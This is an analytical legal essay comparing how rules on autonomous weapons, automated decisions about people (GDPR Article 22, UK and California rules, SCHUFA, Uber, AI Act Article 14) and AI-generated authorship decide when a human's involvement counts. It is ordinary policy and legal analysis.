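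The deletions probably matter more than the word order. In August the International Committee of the Red Cross had asked states to keep the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and the requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC (2026) argued that these two provisions put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. According to 한겨레21, which compared the adopted report with the draft of June 2026, both provisions are missing, as is the limit on the number of engagements. The magazine also lists the clause on mission parameters as deleted, although Turkey's delegate was still referring to a subparagraph on parameters a few hours before adoption.

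Israel's delegate opposed the prohibition, arguing that the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm from the information available before an attack. He said that an attack is not unlawful merely because the attacker could not foresee the weapon's effects, and that unexpected things happen constantly on a battlefield. The American delegation called the clause redundant because another provision already limited the weapons to lawful use. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without objection and only reflected existing law.

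If the Americans are right, the deletion changes no legal duty. But a general instruction to obey the law is less useful to a commander than a specific question he must answer before launch, such as whether he can anticipate the effects of a ten-hour mission over a town. The chair's summary suggests that part of this idea remains, as the report still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances.

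The negotiators had a similar argument about predictability. Turkey objected that nobody can demand absolute predictability from a system that learns. Pakistan answered that it wanted predictable systems, not absolutely predictable ones. Pakistan's distinction seems right, since armies already accept some uncertainty about where a shell will land. The negotiators dropped the word anyway.

According to a commentary at the Lieber Institute, the report does little more than restate existing law. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), regrets that the report doesn't fully reflect the progress made, but considers it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

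### Choosing a group of targets or a class of targets

The report also contains a new definition, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes in full. The definition centres on a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

A person can intervene enough to take a weapon out of the definition. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said before the adoption that he understood "specific group of targets" to mean a grouping, such as a particular formation, that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. A weapon sent against such a group can fall outside the definition. If people have only set a category, and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the weapon still falls under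 the definition.

Suppose an officer sees six tanks on a road and sends drones that divide the six among themselves. He chose the targets, and the drones only decide which drone hits which tank. If he instead orders the drones to attack any tank within ten kilometres, he has chosen only a type of target and left the drones to select the individual tanks. The drones may destroy the same six tanks under either order, but in the first case he could look at each tank, and at the people nearby, before launching. If a seventh tank later joins the column in that case, a drone that attacks it has presumably gone beyond his choice. The distinction between the two orders closely resembles the Pentagon's older one between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

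The chair also stressed that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its designers' purpose. A weapon that can attack by itself would therefore seem to count even if its crew usually approves each target. Aurel Sari, who wrote the analysis in EJIL: Talk!, warns that this could make the definition very broad. In a network of sensors and weapons, a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can feed data to one.

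The definition is narrow in another respect. A 2024 draft would also have covered systems that need "only nominal human input". That phrase was gone by December 2025, and the 2026 definition again depends on the absence of human intervention. An officer who approves each target on a computer's list is intervening, even if he approves them without looking. If the system can't attack without his approval, it falls outside the definition, and the special measures for autonomous weapons don't apply to it, though humanitarian law still governs his strikes. The older phrase would have been hard to apply, because a thoughtless approval looks the same from outside as a careful one. But without it, an army can keep a system outside the definition by requiring someone to press a button before each attack.

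### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group could only make recommendations. The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November, had the authority to decide what to do with the group's work.

Supporters of a treaty had built up considerable pressure by then. In August the UN and the Red Cross called for urgent rules, warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. By early September more than 70 states had accepted the expert group's text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution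 on autonomous weapons*.

But the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what a large majority wants. On 21 November the conference gave the expert group a mandate to draw up an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that states will decide whether the instrument is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after drafting it. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. A diplomat from a country that favours new laws called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

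For now, then, a commander must follow humanitarian law and his own country's policy, and the September text gives him no new legal duty.

### The main positions and the replies to them

American delegates refused the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Their best argument is that weapons and missions differ too much for one threshold. Singapore's delegate gave the supporting example of an air-defence battery, which missiles may reach within seconds, leaving nobody time to intervene meaningfully while the system operates. Requiring such intervention would effectively ban a defensive weapon.

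Critics can accept the example and still object that the American standard has no lower limit. "Good faith" describes the officer's state of mind, so an honest but overworked officer who approves every target within seconds might satisfy it. In a Lieber Institute analysis, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani are fairly sympathetic to the American position, but they cite reports of rushed approvals in Gaza as evidence that flexible judgement can become nominal oversight. They recommend minimum review procedures and stricter requirements for high-risk functions. That would also answer the objection about variety, since the minimums could differ by weapon.

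Turkey joined the consensus in September on the understanding that "control" and "human judgement" create no new legal standards. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the words should not require constant direct human control at every phase, and that a weapon may navigate or defend itself within parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the detailed rules on attacks. It can fairly argue that a state shouldn't acquire a treaty's duties by agreeing to a technical text. The usual reply is that the basic duties to distinguish and to avoid excessive harm bind every state as customary law, which means much of the text imposes no new duties on Turkey. Turkey also holds that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument, which is harder to reconcile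 with what most of the other states were there to do.

China speaks of meaningful human control and supports a binding treaty "when conditions are ripe". It would prohibit only weapons that are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate in their effects, and able to evolve beyond human control. A ban this narrow might be adopted, because hardly any government would defend such weapons. But a weapon must have all five traits to be banned, so one that can't tell a soldier from a farmer would escape the ban if it had an off switch. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) points out that this leaves wide scope for weapons with a human on the loop, and that China is developing many of the capabilities its proposal would leave legal.

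The Red Cross takes a position between constant supervision and none. Its delegate told the September session that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", but does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself. To control the effects, people must be able to anticipate, direct and limit them, which is why the Red Cross cares so much about limits on area, duration and targets. This position can also allow for Singapore's battery, whose crew can control the effects by choosing where to place it and when to switch it on.

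The ICRC (2026) also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A school where troops are sleeping is a military objective only because of how it is being used. It becomes civilian again when they leave, and a weapon already launched may not detect that change. Under the proposed restriction, armies could not use autonomous weapons against some targets that they may lawfully attack by other means. Canada's delegate objected more generally that the measures on human control should depend on the context and need not all be met together. Earlier in the same meeting, the ICRC had argued that the measures contain no fixed numbers, so making them optional would leave them meaningless.

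The states seeking a treaty include Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, which led the effort in November. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. Austria fears that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way. Panama says human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon violates the law.

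Russia replies that existing law applies fully to these weapons and that states should choose their own forms of control. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. The United States also considers existing law sufficient, and worries about restrictions that its adversaries would not follow.

States disagree about what existing law requires, which weakens the claim that it suffices. In September they could not agree whether it obliges an attacker to anticipate the effects of his weapon, a question close to the centre of the subject. A treaty could settle this, but one without the United States and Russia would mostly bind states that already accept its content. That is a good reason to keep negotiating under a consensus rule, even though everyone finds it frustrating.

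### Telephone calls and weapons compared

A commander who launches an autonomous weapon remains responsible even if he chooses neither the exact target nor the moment of the strike. A soundboard operator, who picks every recorded sentence the consumer hears, has a stronger claim to be the source of the output when measured by time, veto and authorship. But the FTC's staff and the FCC both treat the operator's call as a recording.

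| | Soundboard operator | Commander using an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Time to intervene | A second or two before each clip | Often hours or days before launch, possibly none before a strike |
| Veto power | Can withhold any clip or cut it off | Can refuse to launch, but may be unable to stop the weapon afterwards |
| Authorship | Selects and orders sentences that others wrote | Sets the class of target, the area and the duration, while the weapon selects the targets |

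The results differ because the rules protect different things. The consent rules for telephone calls protect people from a nuisance. Regulators can ignore the operator's choices without letting anyone escape responsibility, because the company is liable for false statements either way. If the rule is too broad, a careful firm loses only some sales.

The GGE on LAWS draft holds people responsible "for their decisions with regard to" autonomous weapons and states that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. If commanders answered only for the targets they picked themselves, they could reduce their responsibility by leaving more of the choice to the weapon, and the most autonomous weapon would carry the least legal risk for them. They would then have less reason to be careful before an attack, and humanitarian law depends on that care to protect people from being killed unlawfully.

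So the commander is the author of his decision to launch a particular weapon in a particular place under particular limits, though not of each strike that follows. The limits on targets, area and duration matter because they define what he decided. Without them, he would be answering for something he could not have described when he gave the order.

Neither test would work well in the other field. A robocall company chooses the script, the numbers and the hours of calling, and it can switch the machine off at any time, so it controls the effects of its calls better than most commanders control the effects of their weapons. If that control were enough to make a call live, almost no robocalls would need consent. And if courts treated every strike a machine delivers as the machine's, as regulators treat every clip as a recording, an officer who had studied a target for three days and approved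 it could use that rule as an excuse.

The comparison can hide a limit on the commander's responsibility. A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge. If a commander took every reasonable precaution and his weapon still misidentified a bus as a troop carrier, he has probably committed no crime, although his state may owe reparation if the attack was unlawful. The law can treat the launch as his decision without blaming him for the harm to the people on the bus.

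## Rules on automated decisions about people: when a reviewer counts

Many duties in laws on automated decisions about people apply only when a machine decides alone. An applicant who is refused a loan by software alone can often demand an explanation and a human review, but may have neither right if a loan officer refuses it with the software's help. The 2026 weapons definition has a similar gap, because an army can keep a targeting system outside it by having someone press a button before each attack.

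When the officer plays a large enough part in the decision, the law classifies the refusal as a human decision. The bank is responsible for the refusal either way, and the officer is not normally liable to the applicant.

A bank can avoid the duties that apply to automated decisions by giving its officers files, training and the power to disagree with the software. It can also try the much cheaper option of paying an employee just to click "confirm". If this were enough to avoid the duties, a rejected applicant would be worse off than if the software had refused him openly, because nobody would have considered his case and he could not demand that anyone do so. Lawmakers and regulators have therefore had to work out which reviewers count.

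### The European test

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

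European data protection authorities have rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let a reviewer's single click defeat the right. Under their joint guidelines, quoted in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) by the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a company can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and its oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer should consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

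The Dutch document, a consultation draft that the authority finalised in July 2025, shows why the data matter with the example of a warehouse worker. Software flags him as an underperformer because he clocked in later than his colleagues. A reviewer may quickly notice that he had a dentist's appointment that day, but only if she can see more than the flag. The authority warns that the decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot consider such facts.

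In another of its examples, a recruiter interviews a candidate and doubts that he can lead, but software has given him a 9 for leadership based on his cover letter. The recruiter may begin to distrust her own judgement, because she can't explain it as clearly as the software's score. She has the authority to disagree but may find it hard to use.

The authority concedes that reviewers have their own biases and that software assesses some factors better. It argues for human review because a person can notice when a case is unlike the ones the designers had in mind. A company could fairly object that a reviewer who corrects one unusual case but wrongly overrules three sound decisions makes the results worse. Article 22 still applies, however accurate the system is.

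In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the article from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. This would weaken the incentive to employ nominal reviewers, partly because companies could more easily make decisions without any reviewer.

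### The British and Californian tests

The UK Parliament rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The same phrase appears in the separate rules for law enforcement, where it has been fully in force since 5 February 2026 (*Automated individual decision-making*, 2018).

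The British regulator, the ICO, interprets the phrase in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where "ADM" means automated decision-making. The reviewer should assess the decision while she can still affect it, and have the discretion and authority to change it. She should be trained well enough to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should take into account the data and factors behind the decision. She must do this in every case, because spot checks leave the other decisions with no human involvement. The organisation should also record how she took part.

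According to the ICO, designing or building a system does not count as involvement, because it happens long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person. A commander's choices before launching a weapon do count, because he is supposed to know roughly what it will meet, whereas the designer of a credit model knows nothing about someone who applies three years later. The ICO treats simple rules differently. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and its till rejects the others, the ICO regards the shop's staff as having made the decision.

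British organisations now have less to gain from a nominal reviewer than European ones, because they may automate most significant decisions as long as they provide safeguards. The restrictions are tighter for sensitive data such as health records. One safeguard is a human review on request. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls this "human intervention", to distinguish it from "human involvement", which takes place before the decision and keeps that decision outside the rules on automated decisions.

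The guidance is not final. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November 2026, still lists it as forthcoming. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

California's privacy agency first proposed a broad rule, then adopted a narrower one. Its draft (CPPA, 2024) covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, meaning that the technology's output was a key factor in the decision, so a lender using such technology would have been covered even if a diligent officer made the final choice. The final regulations, which took effect on 1 January 2026, cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that "substantially replace" means using the output to make a decision without human involvement. Businesses have until 1 January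 2027 to meet the duties on automated decisions.

Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* lists California's three requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it together with other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Lawyers openly advise companies on using this exception. The National Law Review describes it as a way to avoid "burdensome compliance activities", but says fairly senior staff will probably do the reviewing. If so, the definition makes nominal review more expensive, because a company must either pay senior staff to look at each case or accept the compliance duties.

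| | GDPR and European guidelines | UK Act and draft guidance | California's regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can change the decision | Has discretion to alter the decision | Can make or change the decision based on her analysis |
| Competence | Is competent to change the decision | Understands the system's logic, limitations and risks | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Information | Considers all relevant data | Considers the data and factors behind the decision | Analyses the output and other relevant information |
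| If the reviewer does not count | Decision prohibited unless an exception applies | Decision usually allowed, with safeguards | Decision allowed, but consumers generally get notice and a right to opt out or appeal |

Colorado's privacy rules have a middle category for decisions that a person reviews without meaningfully considering the data. Consumers can opt out of these just as they can opt out of fully automated decisions, so a company gains little by adding a reviewer who just clicks approve.

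### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

All these tests concern the person who makes the final decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a company that supplied a score and left the final decision to someone else.

A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse refused to intervene, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 applied to the score.

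In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that the credit agency, SCHUFA, did this automatically. The score also had to affect the person significantly. On this point, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, too low a score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

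The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted, OQ would have a right to an explanation but no way to get one, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Under the ruling, if a bank employee nearly always follows the score, the agency that produced it has already made a decision under Article 22, even if she signs every refusal. The judges looked at what lenders usually did and did not ask whether the employee had the authority to depart from the score.

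That evidence has the same weakness as the targeting officer's approval rate, since employees who study every file will also nearly always agree with a very good score. The court did not have to address this weakness, because the question before it assumed that the lender drew strongly on the score. A credit agency in a later case could try to show that its customers decide for themselves.

### Uber's reviewers

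In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the work of human reviewers at Uber, which had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber argued that employees on a specialist risk team had looked at the cases. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court found the employees' role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had. In a related ruling, the court ordered Uber to tell drivers more about its automated decisions.

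The result depended heavily on who had the burden of proof. The GDPR requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it complies, and Uber had too little evidence of what its human reviewers contributed. If the drivers had been required to prove that the review wasn't meaningful, they would have found it almost impossible, because they couldn't see how the risk team worked.

In a later, larger case, the Dutch data protection authority announced on 21 August 2026 that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers automatically between 2018 and 2022 and for telling them too little about it. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Software suspended accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. The French regulator, CNIL, cooperated in the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch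 authority found a "complete absence of human intervention".

Uber disagrees and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The two positions are compatible if software blocked an account and a person looked at it afterwards. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human being should have looked at the decisions "first". A driver who gets his account back after a week has still lost a week's income. Uber has appealed, and there was no final judicial decision as of October 2026, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

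Other recent penalties have concerned decisions with no reviewer. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 after algorithms rejected credit card applications from people with good credit, according to Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025). Regulators can fairly easily establish that nobody looked at a case, but they need evidence about how a reviewer worked to establish that the reviewer looked without thinking. The Amsterdam ruling of 2023 is therefore the more useful precedent on nominal supervision.

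### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness or screens job applicants. A company can't leave Article 14 by adding a reviewer, because the article is what requires one. (Article 50, on labelling AI-generated content, does have an exception for text that a human has reviewed.)

The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. The system must also let them disregard, override or reverse an output and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

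The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although legislation can waive this for the police and for border, migration and asylum authorities. Separate checks catch more false matches. If each person misses one false match in ten, two people working independently will both miss about one in a hundred, but they will still miss one in ten if the second trusts the first.

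The duty about automation bias is weaker than it sounds, because someone can know about the bias and still have it. In a report on human oversight, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees the EU's own institutions, warned that many common assumptions about how people monitor automated systems are too optimistic, and that accepting them uncritically can lead to flawed oversight that harms people.

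None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, delayed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*.

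### A loan officer who sees only a score

Suppose a man applies for a loan, and a credit agency's software scores him 43 out of 100. The bank normally refuses anyone below 50. His score is low because the agency has confused him with another man of the same name who left a debt unpaid. The loan officer, who can approve any applicant regardless of score, sees his name and score and refuses him.

She has the authority to change the decision, but she hasn't considered the relevant data and couldn't have, so under the European guidelines the refusal is solely automated. The bank therefore needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. If she and her colleagues nearly always follow the score, the score is also a decision under *SCHUFA*, and the agency needs an exception of its own. If the bank gave her the whole file, including the address on the unpaid debt, its refusal might fall outside Article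 22, but the article would still cover the agency's score for as long as the bank's officers drew strongly on it.

She also fails the British test, since she knows neither the data behind the score nor the system's limitations. The refusal may still be lawful if the bank provides the safeguards, which let the applicant explain that the debt isn't his and ask for a person to review the refusal. In a contrasting example from the ICO, a manager reviews an employee's clocking-in records before warning him about lateness. An automated system collected the records and flagged the employee, but the manager's review counts because he looks at the records and makes the decision himself.

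Under California's rules, the officer doesn't count as a reviewer because she analyses nothing besides the output. The bank would have to offer the applicant either a way to opt out of the automated decision or, as the National Law Review explains, an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn it. However, much of the data that banks hold falls under federal financial privacy law instead, so California's rules might not apply to this loan. The 2024 draft of the rules would have covered the bank's software even if the officer had read the entire file, provided that the score was a key factor in her decision.

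From December 2027, Article 14 will apply to the scoring system whatever the officer does. The provider will have to enable her to interpret the output correctly, and she has little to interpret if the system shows her only a number.

She fails the three tests because she lacks information, even though nobody has limited her veto. Her click would have satisfied the weapons definition.

### Time, caseload and the rate of overrides

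Now suppose the bank gives the loan officer every file, a week of training and 400 applications to decide in a seven-hour day, or 63 seconds for each. Formally, she has the authority, competence and information that the laws mention.

None of the three sets a minimum review time, a maximum caseload or a rate at which reviewers should disagree with the software. An officer who never opens the files still doesn't count as a reviewer, because California's definition and the British guidance both require her to do the analysis. But her job description and training certificate don't show whether she does it.

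The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats timing and workload as parts of meaningful intervention. The EDPS checklist on human intervention, published in May 2026, calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high. DLA Piper's commentary on the checklist lists time and independence alongside authority, competence and information. Critics think the legislation itself should go further. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both EU laws fall short on the quality of oversight, and a post on Verfassungsblog (2025) warns that they risk producing only the appearance of oversight.

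There are good reasons not to set a minimum review time in law. A simple application may need 30 seconds and a complicated one an hour, and a bank could satisfy a two-minute minimum by disabling the "confirm" button for two minutes. A required rate of overrides would be worse, since officers who hadn't found enough mistakes would have to reject sound recommendations to reach it. There is a stronger case for limiting caseloads, because a limit restricts what the employer can demand and a regulator could check it from the bank's records. The limit would have to vary with the kind of decision.

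The rate of overrides is still useful as a warning sign. In 2019 the ICO suggested that organisations monitor reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, since their decisions might then count as solely automated (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). This is a better test than the rate alone, because a reviewer who nearly always agrees can defend her decisions by showing how she assessed the outputs. The ICO added that reviewers must be confident they won't be penalised for overriding the system.

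The officer with 63 seconds per file would struggle to produce that evidence. Her bank could show when she opened each file, how long she kept it open, and what she wrote about the applicants she approved despite their scores. Without such records, a court that followed the Amsterdam judges could treat her refusals as automated decisions, even if she had read every page.

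## Rules on authorship, signatures and editorial responsibility

A person can make an AI system's text or image her own in two ways. She can create it, by using the system as a tool to shape the words or picture, or she can adopt it, by signing, filing or publishing it as hers, whatever produced it. Copyright law requires creation, but adoption is enough under court rules on signatures, so a lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for sentences she neither wrote nor read.

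### Prompts and copyright

American copyright protects expression but not ideas. Anyone may paint a cat in spectacles reading a newspaper, but each painter can stop others from copying her version. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) applies this distinction to prompts, the instructions people type into generative AI systems. The office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to make them its authors.

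To show why, officials asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in a robe with spectacles, a pipe and the Sunday newspaper, and added a long list of instructions on lighting and style. Gemini followed some of them but left out the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. It also added much that the officials had not mentioned, such as the cat's breed and pose and a human hand holding the newspaper. When they ran the same prompt again, they got a very different cat.

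The U.S. Copyright Office compares the user of an AI system to a client who commissions a picture. Under American law, a client who gives an artist detailed directions is not the author of what the artist paints. But a man who assembled a set of maps and told a printer exactly how to combine them was the author of the combined map, because the printer only followed his instructions mechanically. A person can therefore be the author of something other people made, provided that she left them no creative decisions.

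The office holds that rewriting a prompt many times does not help a user claim authorship, because copyright protects original expression, not hard work. It also rejects "authorship by adoption", the theory that a user becomes the author by accepting an output as her own. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, illustrated the problem with someone who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery, and who is not its painter even though he had the idea first and chose the picture.

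Photographers also take hundreds of pictures and keep one, but the office distinguishes them from users of image generators by how much they control the result. A wildlife photographer who leaves a camera running still chooses its angle, location, speed and exposure. She can't predict when a deer will walk past, but she largely determines how it will look if it does. On this view, authorship depends on the degree of control rather than on predictability. Fixing an image generator's random starting point therefore doesn't make the user an author, since he can get the same cat every time without having decided what it looks like.

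People can still get copyright for what they do before or after an AI system generates something. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses by hand and had an AI system turn it into a realistic image. The US Copyright Office registered the work, but only for the parts of the drawing that were still visible. For an earlier comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, Kashtanova wrote the text and combined it with AI-generated images. The office protected the text and the selection and arrangement of the images, but not the images themselves. Edits are also protected if they are creative enough, but an arrangement of only two or three elements usually isn't.

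Choosing one image out of 600 does not create authorship, but choosing 60 images and putting them in order may. A soundboard operator who builds a ten-minute conversation out of recorded clips is doing something more like ordering the 60 images, although she wrote none of the words.

### *Thaler* and *Allen*

The best-known American case on AI and copyright decided a narrower question than its fame suggests. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system called the Creativity Machine and applied to register copyright in a picture it had made. He named the machine as the sole author and himself only as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and the U.S. Court of Appeals (2025) in Washington agreed, because the Copyright Act requires a human author. Much of the Act would otherwise make little sense, since copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and some rights pass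 to the author's widow or widower. The case ended on 2 March 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

Thaler also argued that the copyright should be his because he made and used the machine, but he raised this too late, and the courts treated the argument as waived, according to the law firm Finnegan. LexBlog reports that the appeal judges did not say how much a human must contribute. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* welcomes the ruling but expects its practical effect to be "thin". That seems right, since few applicants will name a machine as the author when they can name themselves.

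Jason Allen claimed authorship of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he made in 2022 that won a state art competition. By his own account, he entered prompts into the image generator Midjourney at least 624 times. Each time it returned four images. He eventually picked one, had Midjourney generate four variations of it, accepted one of those, retouched it in Photoshop and increased its resolution. The Copyright Office offered to consider registering his own changes if he disclaimed the image Midjourney had generated. He refused and sued in September 2024.

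Allen relies partly on a judge's remark from 1951 about engravers who copy old paintings. The judge suggested that if a clap of thunder makes an engraver's hand slip, he may adopt the accidental variation as his own and claim copyright in it. Government lawyers reply in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the remark concerns an artist's own slips and doesn't let anyone adopt what someone or something else has expressed. They also cite a case in which a home builder gave a contractor a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and later approved the finished drawings. The court held that the builder was not the author of the drawings, even though he could have rejected them.

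Both sides rely on the 624 prompts. Allen offers them as proof of how much he put in. The government says they show how little he controlled, because he had to keep trying until Midjourney happened to produce something he liked, and nothing in the record suggests that the first 623 prompts affected how it processed the last. The government overlooks that Allen presumably learned from each result how to write a better instruction, but he has never shown anyone how detailed his instructions became. He declined to disclose his prompts, comparing disclosure to explaining a magic trick. Without them, a judge can hardly find that they determined the figures, the dresses or the light.

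The law firm McBrayer says the parties have finished their written arguments, and Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) reports that the case was still pending in late May. Even a clear win for the government would leave much undecided, because its lawyers say in a footnote that the case does not concern models released since early 2025, which let users edit an image step by step in plain English. If a user tells such a model to turn one dress green and move the lamp to the left, and only those two things change, the user controls individual elements in a way that Allen couldn't. The U.S. Copyright Office had already accepted that work made with editing tools of this kind can contain enough human authorship, depending on the case.

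### *Li v. Liu* and later Chinese cases

The Beijing Internet Court reached a different result in November 2023. A man named Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and a blogger named Liu used it to illustrate a poem without Li's permission. The judges agreed that only a human can be an author, but they found that Li was one. They held that the picture reflected his intellectual achievement and personal expression because he had chosen more than 150 prompts and then made further adjustments. They ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan.

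The ruling is not a binding precedent in China, and later claimants have had mixed success. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim to pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair that she had made with Midjourney. She could not reproduce the pictures or show that her prompts had given them an original form. That year the Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claimant who had kept no records of how he made his image and could only offer a reconstruction. Chinese judges still accept that prompting can be authorship, but claimants have to prove what they did. Allen might well have lost there too, because he kept his prompts secret.

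Japanese guidelines from 2024 list the number of attempts as a factor in copyright, along with the detail of the prompts, the user's selection among the results and any later corrections. American officials regard the number of attempts as irrelevant. The number has some value as evidence of intent, since a person who tries 200 times has probably been working towards something. It is weaker evidence of authorship, because someone can also press "generate" 200 times without changing a word of the prompt.

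### Patents and the idea in the inventor's mind

Under American patent law, a person can be an inventor without building anything. The test is "conception", which Knobbe Martens, an intellectual property firm, defines as forming in the mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Patents therefore protect something closer to the idea itself, which copyright doesn't protect.

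In February 2024, the US patent office told examiners to apply a test for joint inventors to anyone who had invented something with AI. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the person had to contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or putting it into practice, the contribution had to be substantial compared with the whole invention, and it had to go beyond explaining what was already well known. The office withdrew this guidance in November 2025. Under the USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025), the same standard applies whether or not the inventor used AI, and only a natural person can be an inventor. The new guidance treats AI systems as comparable to laboratory equipment, according to Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025).

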